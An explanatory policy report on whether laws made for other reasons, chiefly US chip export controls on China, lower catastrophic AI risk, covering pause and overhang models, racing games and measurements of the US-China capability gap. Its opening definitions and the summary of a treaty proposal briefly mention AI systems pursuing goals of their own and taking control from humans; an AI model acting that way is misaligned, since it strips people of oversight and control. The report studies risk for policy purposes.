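# Whether policies passed for other motives end up reducing catastrophic AI risk

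## When does a policy made for another reason reduce catastrophic AI risk?

In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, chiefly to hold back the Chinese military. The drafters did not have to decide whether the restriction would also make an AI disaster less likely.

Much of the law that binds AI developers was written for reasons other than preventing a catastrophe. Legislators wrote privacy statutes to protect personal data and copyright statutes to pay authors. Local officials block data centres because residents worry about electricity bills. Governments subsidise chip factories to create jobs and secure supplies. All of these measures affect the companies that build the most powerful AI, and any of them may raise or lower the odds of a catastrophe.

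Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The cause could be misuse (such as a terrorist group designing a pathogen with a model's help), an accident, or an AI system that pursues goals of its own. A safety-motivated rule is one whose stated main purpose is to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. An other-motive policy is one that a government adopts mainly for another purpose but that also affects how people build, spread or use AI.

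### Sorting policies by motive

Most policies have more than one motive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if companies build it soon. Scher and colleagues want a halt because they fear such systems would take control, but they point out that it would also address mass unemployment, misuse and instability between states. People who do not share their fear may therefore back the treaty, and if it passed with their support, it would have several motives.

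Three kinds of evidence still allow a rough classification. The legal text comes first, since a legislature or agency adopts it as a whole, often with a clause on purposes. Sponsors' statements add detail, though sponsors say different things to different audiences. The third is coverage, meaning what the rule applies to, which is harder to misrepresent. A rule aimed at dangerous AI tends to select systems by their capabilities or the scale of their training. For example, the draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in computing), whoever carried it out. A rule aimed at a rival restricts buyers by country and does not restrict an identical model used at home. A privacy law covers a dentist's records as well as a chatbot. Where the three kinds of evidence disagree, text and coverage should count for more than what a sponsor said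 in an interview. A statute that attaches a catastrophe clause to an industrial subsidy is easiest to understand as two policies.

### Five things a policy can change

The classification doesn't establish how a policy affects catastrophic risk. Judging that requires a list of factors that make a catastrophe more or less likely, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) provides one. According to the paper, the risk increases with racing between companies or states, the spread of powerful AI to many actors, and the arrival of new technologies for which the world is unprepared. The paper's list of factors that reduce the risk includes cooperation between nations, tight security around models, the ability to slow or halt development, and research that lets developers shape their systems' goals.

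Whether a particular law reduces catastrophic AI risk depends on how it affects five things: how fast frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) advance, how many actors have them, how hard developers race, how good the safeguards are, and how much outsiders can see. Safeguards include refusals, monitoring, protection against theft and anything else that stops a model from doing harm.

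Speed matters because safety research and institutions need time. The number of actors matters because each new holder of a dangerous model might misuse it and must be included in any later agreement to stop. Publishing a model's learned parameters (open weights) is the extreme case, because nobody can recall them. A developer that fears being overtaken has less room for caution and is more likely to miss signs of danger. Visibility matters because regulators cannot respond to a danger inside a company unless they know about it.

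The same policy can reduce risk in some ways and add to it in others. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that companies reserve part of their computing power for safety research and publish the code and results. This would let outsiders see more of the research, but rivals would learn more too. A company might also keep its best methods out of the safety research to avoid leaking them, which would make the research less useful. The group therefore allows exceptions, but says it is unsure what they should cover.

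### The counterfactual test, and why burdens mislead

A policy's effect is the difference between the world with the policy and the world that would have existed without it. Comparing the years before and after a law can easily mislead, because much of the AI field is growing anyway. The computing power used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, so a country's AI industry can expand after a restriction and still be much smaller than it would have been. A before-and-after comparison can also overstate a law's effect. If the law requires a safety test that companies were already running, full compliance is almost no evidence that the law changed anything. If the law stops a project that then moves abroad, the drop in domestic activity overstates the effect.

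A policy's cost to companies is easy to observe but may be a poor guide to whether it reduces catastrophic risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research to make models stronger, and safety research. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Gan separates two sources of danger: "state hazard", which builds up with every month that a model of a given strength is in use, and "step hazard", which comes with each advance to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so the step hazard stays the same while the state hazard grows. Total risk therefore rises unless someone uses the extra months to make the systems safer.

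In Gan's analysis, a laboratory running at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually every mental task. A rule that guarantees minimum shares of computing power to customers and to safety research stretches this to 30 months. If the safety research accomplishes nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under ten other sets of assumptions about how safety research works, rules of this type with the same one-year delay lower the probability by between 15 and 71 points. The sizes of these effects rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured them. But the increase in the first case follows from the model's structure, in which limiting capability research to a smaller constant share of computing power adds danger when safety research is useless.

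So a law can delay the industry by a year and still increase catastrophic risk. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. The AI Futures Project favours slowing down, but it too calls its own limits on pace "imperfect proxies" for the real aim of lowering risk.

### The inputs to AI, and what happens when one runs short

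A policy made for another reason usually affects AI through the inputs developers need. The four main ones are compute, algorithms, data and talent. Chip controls affect compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Algorithms are the methods of training, and better ones get more capability out of the same compute. Privacy and copyright law affect data, the material models learn from. Immigration rules affect talent, the people who do the research.

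Restricting one input rarely slows progress in proportion. In Gan's model, the speed of progress is φ(F) × (xK)^ε, where K is the laboratory's total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is when the best available model has capability F. The main scenario sets ε at one half, so cutting research compute to a quarter halves the speed. The scenario also assumes that the laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so a year after the cut it has as much compute as it had before, but still a quarter of what it would have had without the cut.

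Meanwhile, the chip shortage gives researchers more reason to look for algorithms that need less computation, and companies can put money they cannot spend on hardware into data and staff. Any better algorithms they find can spread to other developers and can still be used when chips become available again.

This is why Scher and colleagues would not rely on a compute limit alone. They note that as algorithms and data improve, the same amount of training compute quickly yields more capable models. Their ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would therefore permit stronger models over time, so they also propose restrictions on the research itself. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that even a rule devoting every chip to serving customers would have gaps, because companies could generate data for later training and their engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

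The inputs are also becoming harder to separate, because AI models now do part of the work of AI research and compute can therefore stand in for talent. In Gan's scenario, research runs ten times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the start, with the same compute. In such a world, restricting chips would also restrict the labor available for research.

When one input stops improving but the others don't, unused potential can build up, which researchers call an overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) explains it with a thought experiment. Suppose the whole world banned progress in AI capabilities for five years, while chips kept improving, and then lifted the ban completely. Developers could immediately train models with far more compute than anyone had used before, and capabilities might jump back to the old trend. Safety researchers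 would then have less time with the newest models than under steady progress, and society would have less time to adjust to each stage. Such a policy could delay AI for years and still leave the world more exposed at the end.

### Grace's case for slowing down

Slowing AI down was long an unpopular idea, even among people who feared that AI would cause extinction. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, tried to change this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She observed that her colleagues would attempt enormous technical projects to make AI safe but dismissed the idea of having less of it. She leaned towards slowing down and asked people to think about it before ruling it out, but she did not claim to have shown that any particular measure was wise.

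She argues partly from history that societies often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering have all developed more slowly than they could have. Technologies can also be delayed without anyone trying to hold them back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She infers that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose.

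Restraint also does not require a world government. Grace lists ordinary routes, including funders moving their money, laboratories publishing less, stigma, and regulation of the production and trade of computing hardware. Similar local rules in many places could achieve much of what a treaty would. She criticizes the habit of dismissing a rule as worthless because some dangerous project would escape it, since a partial obstacle still has some effect.

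The part of her argument most relevant to policies with other motives is her reply to the complaint that regulators do not understand advanced AI. She says that when the goal is to slow a broad field, "ignorant regulations do just fine at that every day", usually unintentionally, whereas speeding up one particular thing takes understanding. This seems right. On her reasoning, a clumsy law made for an unrelated purpose can plausibly slow AI progress. It is much less likely to improve safeguards or open companies to inspection by accident, because somebody has to design those measures.

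The obvious difficulty is that if one side slows, its rival may win. Grace answers with a simple game in which two players each own goods worth ten units. Building a weapon uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. Building is then always the better choice, as in the usual picture of an arms race. She then adds a chance that any building at all destroys both players' goods. At 50 percent, the case she works through, each player does best by building if the rival builds and holding off if the rival holds off. With the same payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the rival does when the chance of ruin is under 45 percent, and never the better choice when it is over 90 percent. She stresses that the numbers are invented. Still, the game shows that whether AI is a race depends on how dangerous one thinks it is, and that two nervous players might both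 stop if each could trust the other to.

She argues that a delay of even a year or two gives safety research more time and gives politics a chance to shift. Public opinion can move fast, as it did in February 2020, and a first delay might lead to a second.

### The overhang objection and the replies to it

Grace's essay listed the main objections to delay, which are that progress may be smoother, and so safer, if it happens as soon as possible, and that safety work may be worth more if done later on more advanced systems. She thought these points could go either way. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she put the overhang objection more sharply. If hardware sets the real pace, a company that declines to build its next model doesn't slow progress but hides how far it has come, and the next release will be a bigger jump. She agreed that slowing the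 visible consequences of AI while the underlying progress continues could be worse than doing nothing.

She replied with a political argument. A six-month pause might well do little on its own, she said, but it would make a later pause that is long enough to matter more likely, because people would know that pausing is possible.

A second reply comes from a search for precedents by her group, AI Impacts. It looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology, its main input kept improving, and the technology then leapt ahead. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, jet engines matured in military aircraft, and in 1963 a jet-powered car began two years of very rapid gains. Those gains still fell somewhat short of the earlier trend.

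AI Impacts offers three explanations. First, temporary bans seldom end without leaving some restrictions in place. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA was replaced by guidelines, and the field is still under stricter rules than before the moratorium. Second, investors and students leave a field that governments have shut down, and the students are slow to return. Third, AI companies buy so many of the specialised chips that a ban on AI would also slow the chips' development.

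These explanations apply better to a general ban than to many policies passed for other motives. A restriction on one country leaves demand for chips elsewhere intact, so the chips keep improving. An export rule that officials can relax on their own authority is also more likely to end suddenly than a statute. The absence of precedents is only somewhat reassuring, because few past technologies depended on an input that improved as fast as computing does.

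Gan models a pause during which compute keeps growing but nobody learns anything about safety, and finds that its effect on risk depends on when it starts. The pause prolongs exposure to the model already in use. Afterwards the laboratory has more compute, so it spends less time in each later, more dangerous stage than it would have without the pause. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause at the very start adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard and removes 0.201, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points (a cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H)). A pause that starts after about month 13 of the 18 raises the probability, because the laboratory then spends the year with a much more dangerous system.

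On this account, the catch-up growth that worries critics is what makes an early pause safer. But the result assumes that the danger of each advance is proportional to its speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the danger, say because testers cannot keep up, a fast catch-up could cancel the gain. Nobody has evidence that would settle this. The AI Futures Project takes the danger seriously. Its plan for an international agreement proposed that states be able to destroy one another's compute if the deal collapsed, so that idle chips could not feed a sudden surge. It also holds that time late in the process is the most valuable, since smarter AI systems can help with safety research. This does not contradict Gan's result for a late pause, which assumes that no such research succeeds.

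### Which technologies come first

Differential technological development is the idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed. For example, the world is safer if a vaccine platform arrives before the tools to engineer a plague, even if both arrive in the same decade. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) says that applying this idea as policy would mean delaying all the risky technologies together, including advanced AI, synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology, while funding research that protects against them. Delaying AI alone would leave people exposed to the others in the meantime. The paper concedes that the coordination required may be unachievable.

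The value of a year's delay depends on what people learn during it. In one plan in Gan's model, a laboratory first spends a year using all its compute for safety research. It then makes the same sequence of capability advances as before, a year late. Because its compute has quadrupled, these advances take only one eighth of it instead of one half, and the rest goes to more safety research. Even at the lowest productivity of safety research for which this plan can meet the model's commitments on danger and delay, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The rule that guaranteed minimum shares also delayed the final milestone by a year, but it did harm where safety research achieved nothing.

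This standard is hard for policies with other aims to meet. A law that slows dangerous capabilities and protective research equally delays both without changing which comes first. Some laws may slow protective research more, since large companies can afford compliance staff and small research groups cannot. Grace, for example, estimated that European data rules and ethics review together accounted for perhaps more than half the effort of a survey she had run, though she said she might have misread the rules.

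## How much have chip export controls slowed Chinese AI?

American export controls on AI chips are the most ambitious attempt so far by one country to hold back another's AI. In public measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by roughly four to nine months. The controls probably explain part of that gap. The size of that part is much harder to estimate, because Chinese developers would have trailed for other reasons too, and because chips have gotten past the rules from the start and the rules have changed almost every year.

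### How the controls work

An export control requires a seller to get government permission before certain goods, software or technology reach foreign places or people. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and grants licences. Whether an AI chip needs a licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going and who will use it.

BIS measures a chip's power by its "total processing performance", or TPP, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800, just below the TPP of Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training large models when the first rule came out in October 2022. American law also applies to factories abroad, so a Taiwanese manufacturer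 that uses American tools or designs needs the same permission to sell to China.

A second set of rules restricts exports of the machines that make chips. Without these rules, China could respond to a chip ban by making its own chips. A chip ban affects developers as soon as they want to expand, while an equipment ban takes years to reduce the number and quality of chips that Chinese factories make, compared with what they otherwise would have made.

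### Changing rules and changing reasons

The October 2022 rule was officially meant to keep advanced chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance systems. It covered only chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and kept selling nearly the same products to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. BIS dropped the test for link speed in October 2023, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing performance score of just under 2,400 was low enough that it needed no licence. DeepSeek's success, often cited as proof that the controls fail, rests partly on a chip that the first rule did not cover.

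In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing and sorted countries into tiers. It came closest of all the chip measures to naming a catastrophic danger, since it cited the risk that AI would help people build weapons of mass destruction. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied governments, and BIS gave similar reasons, saying the rule would burden American companies and strain relations with friendly countries. BIS did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026.

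The administration reversed its policy on weaker chips twice in 2025. In April it began requiring licences for the H20, citing the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. In July it let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China second-rate chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The US government also negotiated a 15 percent share of the revenue. The Chinese government discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

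In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The government's share rose to 25 percent, according to ArcaMax's report of his announcement. The January 2026 rule that put this into effect set conditions that included requiring Chinese buyers to screen their own customers and independent laboratories in the United States to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). At a House hearing that month, lawmakers and expert witnesses said China was not about to overtake the United States in AI but warned that better access to chips could change that.

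### Licences for 879,868 chips

According to figures made public in November 2026 in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 under this policy. Some were for Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

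The records list exactly 879,868 approved chips, about a quarter of the number requested, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. Tencent was approved for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. Nvidia's applications also named two firms that Mast described as suspected smuggling fronts, although every application rated the risk of diversion as "low".

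By a rough calculation, Tencent's chips would perform about 4.6 × 10^26 operations in three months if they were all H200s in a single cluster running at 40 percent of peak speed. That is close to the highest published estimates of the computation used to train any model by the end of 2025.

Few of the approved chips appear to have been delivered. As of 11 May the records listed them as "approved, not shipped". Nvidia has since said that it made limited, authorised shipments and then stopped sending H200s to China. It reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from the H200 and related sales there. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said sales stayed low because Beijing had not authorised imports. If so, Chinese policy restricted China's supply of American chips more than US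 export controls did for part of 2026.

The disclosure drew opposite reactions. Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that companies on the Pentagon's list received more than 30 percent of the chips. Stacy Rasgon, a financial analyst, thought approving one chip in four suggested that the review was working, and called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" in the overall market. Both can be right, because a quantity that hardly matters to Nvidia could still be large for one Chinese laboratory.

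### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese developers also get smuggled chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The estimate is very uncertain because successful smuggling leaves no record.

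Rented computing power is even harder to count. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often use chips in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia over a network, which is known as remote access. The chips never entered China and the contracts were private, so customs figures don't record this use.

This supply became a political issue because of a scandal at Nvidia. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that chief executive Jensen Huang stepped down after reports of a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. US authorities also suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies.

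This changed the politics within days, although it did not establish how many chips had leaked. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "a developing consensus" on limiting exports, and White House officials discussed whether to remove Lutnick. Chinese AI companies, expecting tighter rules, tried to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad.

### The rule on remote access

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, and data centres that share work as a single system count as one.

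According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers later changes of use and foreign products in which the chips are only a small component. An operator that bought chips for European customers, for example, needs a licence before using them to serve a large Chinese customer. Operators that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences because BIS sees a risk of diversion there, though American-owned buyers are exempt.

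The threshold equals about 760 H200s. At 40 percent of peak speed, a cluster of that size performs about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. It would take seven years to match the training compute that the research institute Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, but only a little over five months to match that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a strong Chinese model from November 2025. So the rule seriously obstructs anyone trying to rent enough computing power for a frontier training run, but a customer just under the limit could still train a model like those Chinese labs were releasing a year earlier. A customer could also rent from several unconnected data centres, though training one model across them is hard.

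BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. The announcement refers to "super intelligence" chips, but the danger it describes is to US national security, from the misuse of American technology. It does not mention loss of control over AI systems.

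### The chip bills in Congress

Congress had begun trying to take some of these decisions away from the president well before the scandal. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. The act would have treated chip exports to adversaries somewhat like arms sales, with notice to Congress. His committee approved a chip licensing bill by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call (2026). David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, opposed it, arguing that it would limit the president's freedom to use chip exports against China.

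Four bills were pending by November. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track where their chips are. The Match Act would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking machines to China and servicing the ones there. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department tools to restrict offshore chip rentals.

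China objected to a move in July to add three export-control measures to the annual US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The package would ban sales of Nvidia Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200, which is one generation older, could still be sold to China case by case. The package had not become law as of 4 December.

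The sponsors of the Chip Security Act are plainly motivated by competition. In a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement, Mast said the bill "is about winning the AI Arms Race" and talked about battlefields and decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The capability gap is the number of months one group of developers takes to match what another has already reached. To measure it, Epoch AI combines many test scores into a single index and calculates how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Over that period, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

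These numbers are rough. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, a score Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The statistical margin on Kimi's score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the model could have been anywhere from more than eight months behind to ahead of every American model then on the market. An average over many models is more reliable than any single comparison.

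Epoch also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so this too is evidence that the gap is fairly small.

The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a larger gap. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_i − δ_j))). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts ability into a score on which every 200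 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were about twelve times as high.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97 percent to 100 on one competition set, but it scored 32 percent to 71 on a hacking benchmark and 44 to 78 on a private software test. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included private ones that developers cannot train for, which is an advantage over results that a company picks for itself. But CAISI gave each of five subjects equal weight, so a single hacking benchmark counts as much as three mathematics contests. Its formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which fits poorly when a model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

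The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected instead that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows it holding roughly steady. The article also suggested that CAISI may have a political agenda, but that does not explain the result, since CAISI published its scores and formula. The dispute over the trend is harder to resolve because the two organisations test different things.

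Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap between open and closed models was narrowing, at least in hacking. Leading open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, though the gap was somewhat longer on extended tasks (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap between Chinese and US models in scores instead of time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it was 6 percent in June 2026, the lowest Bloomberg Intelligence had recorded, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. A percentage like this does not convert into months, because the time each point represents depends on how fast scores are rising.

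Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was the strongest Chinese model yet at hacking but still well below the frontier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, but the best American models did so on an average of 20. The institutes did not give the gap in months.

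The most recent assessment is more pessimistic about China. Ahmed (2026) reported on 27 November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

These results suggest a gap of about half a year on broad measures, less in mathematics, and more in hacking and long tasks. They cover only released models, so they understate the gap when an American company keeps a stronger model to itself for some months.

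### What a shortage of compute should do

A short calculation shows how large a lag to expect from a shortage of chips alone. Suppose the compute that frontier developers use grows g-fold each year, and a rival always has 1/k as much. The rival reaches a given level T years after the leader, where g^T = k, and so

T = ln k / ln g.

Training compute has doubled every six months over the long run, which is fourfold growth per year (g = 4). Estimates for recent frontier language models are closer to fivefold (g = 5). With g = 5, a tenfold compute shortage (k = 10) means a lag (T) of 1.43 years, or about 17 months, and a seven-month gap implies that k is only about 2.6. With g = 4, a tenfold shortage means a lag of 20 months, and a seven-month gap implies that k is about 2.2.

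Better algorithms shorten the lag. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of h each year, and both sides learn them at the same time. The leader then advances as if its compute were growing gh-fold each year, and the lag T becomes ln k / ln(gh). Published estimates of h are around 3, with wide uncertainty. The table gives the lag in months.

| Rival's share of the leader's compute | Compute alone, g = 4 | Compute alone, g = 5 | g = 5 with shared efficiency gains, h = 3 |
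|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 1/10 | 20 | 17 | 10 |
| 1/20 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

The lag grows further if the rival learns of new methods late. With a tenfold shortage, a six-month delay raises the lag from 10 months to nearly 13.

Chinese developers can partly offset a shortage of chips by copying American models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers and so gets some of the benefit of the compute used to build the stronger one. The Decoder reported that US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. If distillation worked perfectly, the copier would lag only by the time it took to collect the answers and train on them, however few chips it had. Limits on chips would then have little effect on the gap in test scores, and limits on access to American models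 would have more.

Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, a ratio k of about 11. Compute alone would imply a lag of 18 months, and shared efficiency gains would reduce that to 11 months. But Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well, at 148.2 against 150. Something else, such as better engineering, copying or tests that overstate Chinese models' abilities, must have been worth another factor of about three in compute. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, so the factor could easily be two or five. It is more certain that methods have improved a great deal, because Kimi K2.5 is far more capable than GPT-4, released in March 2023, and used less than a third of its estimated compute.

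### Why the gap does not measure the effect of the controls

After a classified briefing in April 2026, Mast and Rick Crawford, who each chair a House committee, said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "have strengthened America's advantage" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Outsiders cannot check what they heard, and Mast sponsored one of the bills to tighten the controls. Better evidence comes from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who has the opposite interest. He said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not a lack of money.

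Still, the size of the gap between American and Chinese models isn't a measure of how much the controls slowed China. Epoch's series starts in 2023, after the first rule, so it has no baseline from before the controls. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before that rule, when no Chinese company had a comparable model. American laboratories had started earlier, with more money and experience with very large training runs. Some of those advantages would have lasted without any controls, but others might have faded by now, in which case the controls would account for more of today's gap than of the gap in 2023.

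The controls were also too uneven for their effect to be followed over time. Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s legally until October 2023, then H20s, and rented or smuggled other chips throughout. For part of 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government discouraged purchases. The gap between American and Chinese AI also depends on how fast American developers move, so it can change without any change in China.

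The formula does help with the missing comparison. Because logarithms add, cutting a rival's compute by a given factor adds the same number of months to its lag whatever k was before. If Chinese developers would have had twice as much compute without the controls, the controls have added about three to six months to the lag. If they would have had four times as much, the controls have added about six to twelve months. The upper end of that range is hard to reconcile with a total gap of about seven months, unless the shortage also pushed Chinese developers into efficiency work and copying that recovered much of the lost time, which it may have. Bloomberg Intelligence describes Chinese companies as taking a leaner approach than American ones, which rely on plentiful Nvidia chips. A net effect of a few months seems most likely, but it could be close to zero.

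Test scores probably understate how much the controls have held back Chinese AI. Companies need chips to run models as well as to train them, so a developer with fewer chips can match a rival's scores and still be unable to serve as many customers or run as many copies. Running fewer copies also slows research, now that AI models do part of it. A laboratory that can run only a tenth as many AI researchers as an American rival will tend to fall further behind, even if each is nearly as good.

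## Does slowing one country's AI make a catastrophe less likely?

Suppose export controls have set Chinese developers back by a few months. Whether this makes a catastrophe less likely depends mainly on what American developers do with the extra months and on how China reacts.

### The case for a slower rival

If Chinese developers fall far enough behind, fewer actors will have the most dangerous models at any given time. Having fewer competitors may also make the race less dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the danger of a catastrophe. In the cases Gan works through, adding laboratories raises the total risk.

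A larger lead also gives the front-runner time to test its models. A company a year ahead of its rivals can spend two months testing a model and stay in front, but a company only one month ahead would lose its place.

The last argument is that export controls could give officials tools to verify a later deal with China. An international agreement to limit training runs, such as the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, would need inspectors who know where large numbers of chips are. Export licensing already makes sellers find out who is buying their chips, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track the chips.

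*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a blog essay by a supporter of the controls, compares them to nuclear non-proliferation. The essay argues that it is best to both stop weapons from spreading and cooperate on reactor safety, but that stopping the spread alone is better than diplomacy alone. It concedes that today's models seem far from dangerous. It also suggests letting Chinese companies rent computing power under supervision, but the remote-access rule of November 2026 goes in the opposite direction.

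### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalizes the argument about leads. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set by chance between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety slows a team by one unit. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

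A team gets a utility of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which gives the rival a utility of at most about s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives the rival s(1 − e). Cutting corners to overtake therefore pays only when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still deters its rival, so

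chance of disaster = 1 − Δ/e, or zero if Δ is at least e.

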